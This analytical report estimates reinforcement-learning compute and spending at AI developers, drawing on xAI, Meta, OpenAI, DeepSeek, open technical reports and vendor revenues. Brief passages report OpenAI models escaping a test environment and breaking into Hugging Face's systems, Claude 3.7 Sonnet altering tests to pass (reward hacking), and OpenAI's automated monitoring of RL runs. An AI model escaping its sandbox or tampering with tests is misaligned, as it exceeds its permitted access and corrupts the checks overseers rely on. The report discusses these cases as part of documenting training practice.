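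xAI didn't say what the bars measure, and outside analysts have disagreed about whether it was FLOP or GPU time. If it was GPU time, the utilisation ranges given earlier (30–50% for large training runs and 5–20% for RL) imply that RL used between a tenth and two-thirds as many FLOP as pre-training. RL's share of Grok 4's total FLOP would then be between 9% and 40%, instead of half.

xAI's page contains nothing that settles this. "At pretraining scale" could refer to the number of chips, the length of the run or the number of operations. The company also reported that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times more compute-efficient, which adds another complication. If that means six times as many operations per GPU-hour, xAI could have achieved a tenfold rise in FLOP with only about 1.7 times the GPU time. If the tenfold figure already refers to GPU time, the rise in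 FLOP could have been as much as sixtyfold. And if the efficiency gain came from learning more per operation, it would not change the FLOP at all, and would belong with better algorithms.

xAI also said that it had collected far more problems with checkable answers, expanding from mostly mathematics and code into many other domains. Grok 4 combined more RL compute with better infrastructure and more varied data, so it is impossible to tell from its benchmark scores how much each contributed.

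The Grok 4 claim is still the most informative of the 2025 disclosures, because it gives a starting point as well as a growth rate. The Decoder puts Grok 3's training above 10^26 FLOP. If RL matched pre-training in operations, Grok 4's RL stage alone would have used more than 10^26 FLOP, at least two hundred times what Amodei's $1 million would have bought at pre-training efficiency six months earlier. Even on the least favourable utilisation figures, it would have used about 10^25. Whichever unit the bars use, RL compute at xAI was no longer negligible by the middle of 2025.

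xAI's chart does not show that other companies had scaled RL as far. xAI was advertising the size of its cluster, and a company with a small RL stage would have had no reason to make such a chart.

### Statements from 2026

Developers disclosed more about RL in 2026, but nothing further about how many FLOP it used. In April Meta published scaling curves for Muse Spark, the first model from its new research division. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) plots the model's results against RL compute "measured in steps". On the training tasks, the share of problems solved in a single attempt and the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Accuracy on tasks held out of training also rose smoothly.

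Meta's curves suggest that RL does more than make a model more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally, because the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts rose along with the single-attempt success rate. Those results come from the training tasks, where a model could also improve by memorising, so the same result on held-out tasks would be stronger evidence. Performance on held-out tasks also improved smoothly, which suggests that the gains carry over to new problems, though Meta's post does not establish how different those problems were.

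Steps are a poor measure of compute, however. The compute used in a step depends on the size of the model and on the number and length of its attempts. During training, Meta penalised Muse Spark for thinking too long. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by writing longer solutions, then learned to shorten them sharply, and later lengthened them again. If the same happened on the training tasks, steps just after the solutions shortened used much less compute than steps just before, and plotting Meta's published curve against FLOP instead of steps would change its shape.

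Meta gave more detail about pre-training. It said its new recipe needed less than a tenth of the training FLOP that its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, had needed to reach the same capabilities, but it gave no such comparison for RL. In an August update, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, Meta said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and used a wider range of environments. That sounds like more RL, but Meta gave no figure.

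OpenAI's statements about RL in the summer of 2026 were about pausing it. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it reported that it had restarted the large run on 28 August and had held back certain larger RL runs for future versions of Astra, its next flagship model, while it tightened security.

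By 2026 OpenAI was planning individual RL runs large enough to delay and announce separately. That fits Amodei's prediction that RL budgets would become very large, but "largest" only ranks a run and doesn't give its size. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the restart, and had described the larger runs as work on later versions. The delayed run therefore probably did not contribute to Astra's benchmark scores at launch.

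OpenAI's disclosures about Astra do not separate the stages of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" together. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. The number of GPUs alone does not determine the amount of compute. For example, 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, Nvidia's standard chip of 2023 and 2024, would perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a month at 30% utilisation and about 1.3 × 10^25 at 5%. If utilisation differed this much between pre-training and RL, an outside estimate made without knowing the split could be wrong by a factor of several, even if OpenAI published the dates of the run.

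The 2026 statements also mention computation that the usual formulas omit. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all RL that involves tools, for models at or above the level of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Since writing the attempts accounts for about a quarter of the operations in RL, monitoring adds only about 5% to the total. But Axios also reported that other models had, for the first time at OpenAI, played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. If those models are large and read long attempts, their share of the compute could be much bigger. OpenAI has not disclosed that share.

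As in 2024, none of these statements gives the number of operations in an RL stage, the number of attempts or tokens, the utilisation of the chips, or the amount spent on trial runs. Of the four companies, only xAI has compared its RL stage with its pre-training, on a chart with no stated unit. A reader can conclude that RL compute rose about tenfold between consecutive models at two companies, but extending that to a compute series for the whole industry requires assumptions that the developers have never confirmed.

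### Which rules require a compute figure

Two laws use total training compute to decide which models they cover, and both totals include RL. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Under the Act's preamble, that total includes all activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The preamble doesn't name RL, but RL before release plainly fits this description.

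A company whose model reaches the threshold must notify the European Commission. It must also keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let companies estimate compute either from chip time or from the size of the model and its training data. Outsiders use the same methods, but a company can use its actual utilisation and token counts. The Act does not require the company to publish the result.

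California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must count later training as well as the original run, and the law lists reinforcement learning as one kind of later training. A model with 6 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 5 × 10^25 of RL is therefore covered, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone. But developers do not have to include the compute figure in the transparency report the law requires.

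Neither law requires a separate figure for RL compute. European officials can obtain a total compute figure that outside researchers never see, but they would have to ask how much of it was used after pre-training.

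## Open technical reports: RL compute in models whose figures are public

Developers that release a model's weights often also publish a technical report, and a few of these reports give the GPU-hours used for RL. Relative to pre-training, the figures range from less than 0.01% to more than 10%. This spread reflects both real differences in RL compute and differences in what each developer chose to count.

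### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek-R1 is the most useful case, because it scored about as well as o1 and DeepSeek published costs for its base model too. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 GPU-hours for training R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for training R1 itself. All of this ran on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for export to China. The R1-Zero figure matches DeepSeek's account of running 512 chips for about 198 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero cost $202,000 and the three items together cost $294,000. Both totals fall within the range of $0.1 million to $1 million that Amodei mentioned in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1.

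*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training the base model. R1-Zero's RL therefore took 3.8% as much chip time as pre-training, and the three items together took 5.5%. Neither percentage includes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips.

An H800 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. Assuming 30% utilisation, the 101,000 hours of RL used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, since V3 activates 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. On these numbers RL added 3.3% to pre-training compute, which is close to its share of chip time. The two figures are close because the assumed 30% is near the utilisation of V3's pre-training, which was about 34%.

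### Two trillion tokens or fifty billion

Before DeepSeek published its costs, Ege Erdil estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter that R1's RL had taken about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute used for pre-training. According to Epoch AI, the model would have had to generate about 2 trillion tokens to use that much compute. Multiplying 2 trillion tokens by 37 billion parameters and by 8 FLOP per parameter per token gives almost exactly Erdil's total. His estimate therefore seems to differ from DeepSeek's figures because of the number of tokens.

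Under DeepSeek's published settings, R1-Zero could not have generated 2 trillion tokens. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. The longest limit DeepSeek set for an attempt was 65,536 tokens, and it applied only late in the run. Even if every attempt had reached that limit, R1-Zero would have generated about 350 billion tokens. R1's own training used less than half as much chip time, so it could hardly have generated the rest of the 2 trillion.

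The GPU-hours also suggest that RL used fewer than 6 × 10^23 operations. To perform that many in 147,000 GPU-hours, the chips would have had to average more than their peak 16-bit speed. They run up to twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but even then they would have needed 57% utilisation, which is very high for RL.

The same check casts doubt on the figure of 10^23. R1-Zero's training could have used that much compute only if nearly every attempt had run to 65,536 tokens, and the attempts were surely much shorter. The solutions that DeepSeek later collected from R1's first round of RL, after removing wrong and hard-to-read ones, averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in code. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, it generated about 53 billion tokens and used 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 0.5% of V3's pre-training compute and implies a utilisation of roughly 4%.

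The average of 10,000 is a guess, and the formula leaves out the compute for attention over long contexts. Still, R1-Zero's RL stage was probably nearer 2 × 10^22 FLOP than 10^23. A utilisation of 4% is low but within the range Denain and Wu use for RL in their appendix.

R1-Zero's RL used 3.8% as much chip time as pre-training, but perhaps only 0.5% as many operations. Chip time is the better measure of what DeepSeek gave up, since those chips could have spent the same hours on pre-training. The operations figure is the right one for adding RL to a series measured in FLOP. Erdil's 20% figure was too high on either measure.

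### DeepSeek's later models

In December 2025 DeepSeek said it had scaled up post-training, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". If that refers to V3's original pre-training, the budget was more than 266,000 H800-hours, at least 1.8 times the total for R1 eleven months earlier. DeepSeek gave only a lower bound, so the growth could be much larger.

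However, the 10% covers more than RL. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and agentic search (in which a model looks things up over many steps), and applied large-scale RL to each. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. Models fine-tuned on this data performed slightly below the specialists, and thousands of further RL steps closed the gap. The 10% presumably includes all of these stages, so RL alone could be well below it. The denominator is also slightly uncertain, because DeepSeek trained the base model on a further 946 billion tokens of text before post-training began.

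*DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the widening gap between open and closed models partly to open developers using too little compute in post-training. This is an informed guess, since DeepSeek could not see its rivals' budgets, and the company was presenting V3.2 as the remedy. DeepSeek says V3.2 performs comparably to GPT-5, but it also changed the model's attention mechanism and built more than 1,800 new environments with 85,000 prompts, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of the extra compute.

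*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training method that makes RL compute harder to count. DeepSeek still trained specialists with RL, but it replaced the final model's own mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and is trained to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to those of a teacher model. The final model therefore received little or no RL directly, although much of its skill comes from RL on the specialists. A count should include the specialists' RL, which a developer could easily leave out.

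### Compute inherited from another model

Distillation is an even bigger problem when the teacher belongs to another company. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute as pre-training. It puts RL compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra at less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model Nvidia derived it from. Both models did well on benchmarks, and Nvidia's scored about as well as R1 and o1.

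These figures are low, but they exclude the RL compute used to train the teacher models. Before the RL stage, Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia used solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Both teachers had already been through RL, which requires generating many failed attempts to find and reinforce the successful ones. A student model that learns from the finished solutions doesn't have to repeat those failed attempts.

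DeepSeek's own distilled models show how little compute distillation takes. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series on about 800,000 examples it had prepared while making R1. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three passes over them with a 32-billion-parameter model take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. By the estimates above, R1-Zero's RL took six to forty times as much.

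DeepSeek reports only 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training, about 0.2% of pre-training. That post-training included distillation from a model in the R1 series, so it already relied on part of the R1 effort. The twentyfold gap between V3's figure and R1-Zero's 101,000 hours therefore overstates how much post-training grew in the weeks between the two models.

There is no obvious way to count inherited compute. Adding all of R1's compute to Llama-Nemotron Ultra's would roughly double the total, from 140,000 to 287,000 GPU-hours (the chips used for the two models are similar in speed). But if every model distilled from R1 were treated this way, a sum across those models would count R1's compute many times. Counting only the compute the teacher used to write the examples avoids this, but omits the larger amount used to train the teacher. A third option is to exclude distilled models, as Ho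 and colleagues did.

In explaining the acceleration at the frontier, it matters whether the record-setting models were trained on the outputs of other models. A leading developer could train a large model with RL, never release it, and use its outputs to train the model it sells. Outsiders would then overestimate how much the released model gained from its own compute. The same error occurs when a developer starts from another company's finished reasoning model, whose weights already reflect earlier RL.

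Llama-Nemotron Ultra also shows that a large RL stage can be a small percentage of a model's compute. Nvidia used more GPU-hours for RL than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. RL's share is lower mainly because the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, about twelve times as much as DeepSeek's V3.

### Reports that itemise compute by stage

Several 2026 reports break compute down by stage, all from organisations that adapted someone else's model. The most detailed is *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), from the legal-information and news company Thomson Reuters. *Thomson* describes how the company adapted Qwen3.5-397B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, for professional work. It applies the chip-time method in the European Commission's guidelines to each stage separately.

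For the larger of Chen and colleagues' two models, continued pre-training (further next-token training on new text) took 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and two rounds of RL took 1.8 × 10^23. They count the models that scored the RL attempts separately, because these ran on 32 extra chips throughout both rounds, adding 2.6 × 10^22. Training on pairs of better and worse answers accounts for most of the remaining compute. RL and its graders together make up 44% of the total of 4.6 × 10^23.

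Grading accounts for about 13% of RL compute for the large model and about 20% for the small one. The share is higher for the small model because Thomson Reuters gave both models 32 grading chips but used fewer chips to train the small one. These figures are useful because most counts omit grading compute, but they are based on the hardware set aside for grading. Chen and colleagues assume that the grading chips were as busy as the training chips, which they may not have been.

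RL's share rises from 44% of operations to 57% of chip time, because the operation count assumes a utilisation of 85% for continued pre-training, 35% for the first RL round and 56% for the second. These values are somewhat doubtful. The 85% is far above the usual range for large runs and may partly reflect how often the chips were busy rather than how many useful operations they performed. The RL values come from the smaller model and have errors of 16 and 19 percentage points. If RL had run at 5% utilisation, RL and grading together would total 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the published figure.

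Low utilisation does occur in practice. *RSIMed* (2026) describes medical models trained by RL on tasks that another model proposes and a judge model scores. The 27-billion-parameter version used 887 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips for 2.75 × 10^20 FLOP. At the peak speed that Chen and colleagues give for the same chip, utilisation was no more than 4%. Even this figure is too high, because the FLOP count includes proposing and judging, while the GPU-hours exclude the server that did this work. A run on four chips is a poor guide to one on tens of thousands, but R1-Zero's utilisation would also have been 4% if its attempts were 10,000 tokens long.

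*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports the RL compute used for two models adapted for Cantonese. In the main RL round, generating attempts at the training tasks took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384, and most of the clock time was spent waiting for these long attempts to finish. The RL stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all the project's other training combined. Failed RL runs took another 775 GPU-hours, which adds 46% to the RL total. Few developers publish the compute used in failed runs, and larger developers may well have had failures too.

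The Indian company Gnani.AI reports almost the opposite split. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano for English and eight Indian languages. Continued pre-training took about 35,100 GPU-hours and fine-tuning about 17,200, while the RL run behind the released model took 763 GPU-hours for 40 steps. RL was therefore 1.4% of the GPU-hours Gnani.AI lists. The list excludes discarded runs, retries and experimental branches, which included further RL with different rewards.

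After those 763 hours, accuracy on 5,000 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, had risen from 51.0% to 85.8%. Raj and colleagues calculate that the change in how often the model put its final answer in a box would alone produce 94% of this gain. The grader looked for a boxed answer, which the model often failed to supply before RL. Among boxed answers, accuracy barely changed.

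So most of this improvement came from the model learning to present answers it could already work out. Such gains take little compute, and a model can make them only once. They could easily inflate returns in the first generation of RL-trained models, when a small amount of RL corrects many faults of presentation at once. But Raj and colleagues' result comes from one model on one benchmark, and better presentation can't fully explain R1-Zero's improvement, since that model's accuracy kept rising over thousands of steps as its solutions grew longer.

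The last three models in the table started from existing models. Their developers did not count the earlier training, so the percentages for these three cover only the training added.

| Model | RL chip time | RL operations (FLOP) | RL relative to other training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours | about 2 × 10^22, at most about 10^23 | 3.8% of pre-training chip time | *DeepSeek-R1* |
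| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero and fine-tuning data | 147,000 H800-hours | – | 5.5% of pre-training chip time | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all post-training | over 266,000 H800-hours, if measured against V3 | – | over 10% of pre-training cost | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | 1.5 × 10^23 at 30% utilisation, 2.5 × 10^22 at 5% | under 1% of pre-training FLOP | Epoch AI |
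| Phi-4-reasoning | – | about 4 × 10^19 | under 0.01% of pre-training FLOP | Epoch AI |
| Thomson-1.0-Large, including graders | 50,500 B200-hours | 2 × 10^23 | 44% of added FLOP | Chen and colleagues |
| Gnani-Evon v3.3 | 763 H200-hours | 8 × 10^20 at 30% utilisation | 1.4% of added chip time | Raj and colleagues |
| CantoneseLLM v2, both sizes | 1,697 GPU-hours | – | 84% of added chip time | *CantoneseLLM v2* |

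The percentages in the last three rows are a poor guide to RL at a company that pre-trains its own models. Thomson Reuters' 44% would be considerably lower if the total included Alibaba's original training of Qwen3.5. Even then, the figure would be hard to interpret, because that training presumably included RL too.

### What the open figures imply for closed models

R1 shows that a developer with a strong base model could match o1's scores in January 2025 for about $300,000 of chip time after pre-training. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic also got large gains from small RL budgets at first, but R1 doesn't show that their budgets were that small. OpenAI had to find out that the method worked, its models may have been larger, and the $300,000 excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

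The corrected R1 figure also weakens Epoch AI's case that the RL compute for o1 and o3 was not far below that of the largest training runs (over 10^26 FLOP). That case relied on R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra each having used more than 10^23 FLOP for RL. R1-Zero probably used several times less than that, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra also used less if utilisation was under 20%. If the starting point is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the largest runs are almost four orders of magnitude above it. OpenAI may have used far more RL compute than DeepSeek, but the figures for open models now provide little evidence that it did.

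Nobody can infer the amount of RL from a benchmark score, because distillation and the quality of the base model account for too much of the result. R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra reached similar scores, though the usual estimates of their RL shares differ by a factor of ten. Phi-4-reasoning did well with hundreds of times fewer operations than either.

The open reports give especially little information about growth in RL compute, which matters for the trend in returns. Only DeepSeek reports comparable figures for two dates, and its second figure is a lower bound that mixes RL with other post-training. In the same year, xAI claimed that Grok 4's RL stage used as much compute as its pre-training. Relative to full pre-training, that is a far higher share than any open developer in the table reports. If xAI's claim is even roughly right, a compute series built from open models would miss most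 of the RL compute at the frontier by mid-2025.

Open developers also have reasons to publish low numbers. Chen and colleagues argue that many institutions can afford to build frontier-level models, and they put the chip cost of their larger model's final training run at under $450,000. They estimate that Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million on development in total, including staff, experiments, domain experts and outside vendors. The final run accounted for about 1% of that total.

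## Spending on environments, expert graders and task data

Part of Thomson Reuters' $40 million went to domain experts and outside vendors. The leading developers buy the same kind of help on a much larger scale. Prices, contracts and vendors' revenues give a rough idea of how much these developers spend.

### What developers buy

An RL environment can be as small as one code repository or as large as a working imitation of the workplace chat program Slack. Barber and Denain, who published their interviews in January 2026, describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, a data service for financial professionals. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, such as building a table of revenue by region from raw figures. A coding environment more often holds just one task, because setting up another repository is fairly cheap.

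Environments are harder to produce than the fixed datasets that developers mostly bought before. According to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), the builder has to allow for a wide range of unpredictable actions and still give the model precise feedback. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, add that the software must respond quickly, or the model spends much of each attempt waiting. It must also recover from crashes and keep the model from getting out of the environment.

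For work without a single right answer, someone has to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a grading model applies to each attempt. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals write rubrics, tasks and full solutions, and sometimes grade a model's answers themselves. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say that contracts for this work typically last at least three months. Mercor, a company that recruits such experts, was paying up to $200 an hour in late 2025, according to The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job* (2025). Its customers included OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

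Developers also pay for quality control. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. A researcher worried about contractors who hand the job to a language model. Large vendors such as Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing charge partly for this supervision and partly for staffing projects faster than a developer could on its own.

### One task from commission to use

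Suppose a developer commissions a bug-fixing task. The builder looks for a bug that programmers have already fixed in a real project, where the fix came with tests. The builder then restores the code to its state before the fix, installs the other software it needs, and writes a prompt describing the problem.

He then has to show that the tests work as a grader. At least one test must fail on the broken code, and every test must pass after he applies the known fix. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that applies these and several other rules to public code. It reduced 450,000 proposed code changes to 21,336 usable tasks, a yield of under 5%. They expect that leading developers use similar pipelines, and they believe some buyers acquire defunct start-ups just to get private code to run through one.

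A grader can meet all these conditions and still reward the wrong thing. The model might copy the fix from a later version in the repository's history. It might also change the tests, as an outside evaluator caught Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing. Earning a high score without doing the task is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to it as the most important sign of quality. The builder has to remove the later history, block access to the test files, and revise the environment whenever a model finds another workaround. One founder said this takes "many many iterations".

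The model that will train on the task must sometimes solve it and sometimes fail, and several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 28% for a group of 16 attempts, 73% for 64 and 92% for 128. Hard tasks therefore need large groups, which take more compute. A task that no model has solved may be impossible, so a careful vendor has a second expert solve it without seeing the answer. Some developers accept a few tasks with a 0% pass rate because these may become learnable later in the run.

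During training, the developer may retire a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, but can reuse it in later experiments and to train later models. Developers also save successful attempts and use them as text in mid-training, so next-token prediction passes some of what a model learns from an RL task to its successor.

### Prices and contracts

Most of the people who discussed task prices with Barber and Denain put them at $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases a very complex software task can cost $20,000. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills. At Mercor's top pay rate of $200 an hour, a $2,000 task would therefore pay for six or seven hours of an expert's time. A $200 task would pay for about forty minutes, so the cheapest tasks probably come from lower-paid workers, or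 from builders who produce many similar tasks at once.

Environments vary more in price. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee cited a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder who sells environments said seven figures or more was common.

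Two founders independently said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive sale. A vendor would want roughly that much if it otherwise expected to sell the same environment to four or five customers. A developer that buys exclusive rights therefore gets perhaps a quarter as many tasks for the same money, though its rivals cannot train on them.

All these prices come from a small group of 18 people, many of whom sell environments. Barber and Denain spoke to nine of them and got written answers from the other nine. The agreement on $200 to $2,000 is reassuring because a buyer confirmed it, but the $300,000 figure comes from one person.

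### How much compute a task absorbs

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much a developer spends on compute for each task. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that sells RL tasks for software engineering, and they argue that developers should buy expensive ones. Their calculation is simple:

- One attempt of 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, costs $7.50.
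- A group of 64 attempts costs $480.
- Using the task in five training runs costs $2,400.

A task priced at $200 to $2,000 would therefore cost between 8% and 83% as much as the compute spent on it. Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to spend only $100 on a task that will use $2,400 of compute. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Five months later, most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were still lower than that.

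The $2,400 figure was a forecast. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues thought an attempt at a frontier task averaged about 100,000 tokens, and they multiplied that by five to allow for another year of growth. Without the fivefold increase, the same calculation gives $480. On their trend, the figure for January 2026 would have been about $940, but Barber and Denain quoted $2,400 as the current cost.

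The group size is also doubtful. Erdil and colleagues say that DeepSeek used 64 attempts per problem to train R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16. Some developers may well use 64, but with 16 the compute cost per task falls to $600.

The price per token matters even more. Erdil and colleagues use $15, the price xAI charged customers for text from Grok 4, because xAI could have sold the same chip time instead of training with it. That price is right for a developer deciding how to use scarce chips, but it is too high to compare with compute bills. Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If xAI's margin on Grok 4 had been similar, $2,400 of compute at retail prices would have cost xAI about $360.

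The calculation errs in the other direction by omitting the cost of updating the weights, which takes about three times as many operations as writing the attempts. Chips are used more fully during updates, so this extra cost is probably less than three times the cost of writing the attempts. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the calculation | Compute per task | Price of a $200–$2,000 task relative to its compute |
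|---|---|---|
| None | $2,400 | 8–83% |
| 16 attempts instead of 64 | $600 | 33–333% |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt instead of 500,000 | $480 | 42–417% |
| Compute at cost, assuming an 85% margin | $360 | 56–556% |
| Weight updates included, at the same price per operation | $9,600 | 2–21% |

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt separately guessed that the compute for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000 per training run, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. On his figures, a $200 task could cost from a fifth to twenty times as much as the compute used on it in one run, so it isn't clear whether developers spend more on a typical task or on the compute to train with it. Greenblatt agrees with Erdil and colleagues that a sensible developer would keep the two within about a factor of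 ten.

### The billion dollars that Anthropic discussed

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* and many others repeated the figure, which has become the usual estimate of a leading developer's spending on them. The figure comes from a discussion, though, and Anthropic has not confirmed that it spent the money.

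*RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investor Wing VC, gives a far lower estimate. It says Anthropic is apparently the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments, but puts the company's spending with those vendors in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Both figures could be right if the billion included other subjects, expert labour and Anthropic's own staff, or if spending rose steeply after Wing VC made its estimate. Otherwise, Anthropic's actual purchases were perhaps a tenth of the plan or less.

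Barber and Denain note that Anthropic's planned $1 billion is about 5% of the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026. They acknowledge that Anthropic is the smaller company, and figures for its own compute spending are now available. Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance* (2026) puts that spending at $7.3 billion for 2025, including $2.3 billion in the first half. The remaining $5 billion and the $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 add up to about $14 billion for the twelve months from July 2025. The $1 billion would have been about 7% of Anthropic's total compute spending in that period.

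Some of that compute served customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, or about two-thirds, went to training, research and internal use. If the share was similar in the previous six months, research compute for the year was about $9 billion, and the environment budget would have equalled 11% of it. That is twice the ratio of Anthropic's planned budget to OpenAI's compute, but it still assumes Anthropic spent the full $1 billion.

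These shares are lower than most of those in the table because research compute also includes pre-training and many experiments, while the per-task calculation covers only RL on that task.

A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or five million at $200. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. They believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic does, and they report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for its ChatGPT agent. At $20,000 each, 900 copies would cost $18 million, so if OpenAI's data budget is near $1 billion, most of it must go to more complex products and to experts' time.

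### What vendors' revenues show

Vendors often announce annualised revenue, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. These announcements are more recent than the reports about developers' budgets, and some show surprisingly fast growth.

| Vendor | Date | Revenue, annualised unless marked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | over $1.4 billion (full year) | Kourabi and Patel |
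| Surge | January 2026 | close to $1 billion (outside estimate) | Kourabi and Patel |
| Handshake | first half or summer of 2026 | over $1 billion | Inc. Russia |
| Mercor | March 2026 | $1 billion | Outlook Business |
| Mercor | July 2026 | $2 billion | Outlook Business |
| Mercor | November 2026 | $3 billion | NDTV |
| Micro1 | August 2026 | $500 million | Inc. Russia |
| Snorkel AI | September 2025 | about $20 million | CNA |
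| Snorkel AI | September 2026 | over $350 million | CNA |

The Mercor figure for November comes from a post by its chief executive, Brendan Foody, quoted in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Mercor keeps much less because it pays most of its revenue to contractors. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, likewise puts Micro1's revenue after such payments at only $150–200 million. But the total before those payments is the right measure of inputs, because it is what customers spent.

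In the summer of 2026, Mercor, Handshake, Surge, Micro1 and Snorkel together had annualised revenue of nearly $5 billion, if Surge's had not changed since January. That is about 16% of the roughly $31 billion total for OpenAI's projected spending on research compute and Anthropic's, annualised from the first half of the year. Google, Meta and others also buy from these vendors, so including their compute would lower the percentage, while adding other vendors and in-house work would raise it.

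An unknown part of the $5 billion has nothing to do with RL. Scale AI grew by labelling data for self-driving cars, and labelling companies long made their money from simple, high-volume jobs. Most now sell RL tasks as well, but they announce one combined figure. Snorkel is the clearest example of the new demand. CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that nearly all of the company's growth followed the September 2025 launch of a service that supplies finished datasets and RL environments, but nobody outside Snorkel knows how much of its revenue comes from environments.

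Mercor had more than 100 customers by November 2026, over twice as many as a year earlier. Some of its recent growth came from businesses that train or test their own models, and those businesses' spending contributes nothing to the record scores of OpenAI or Anthropic.

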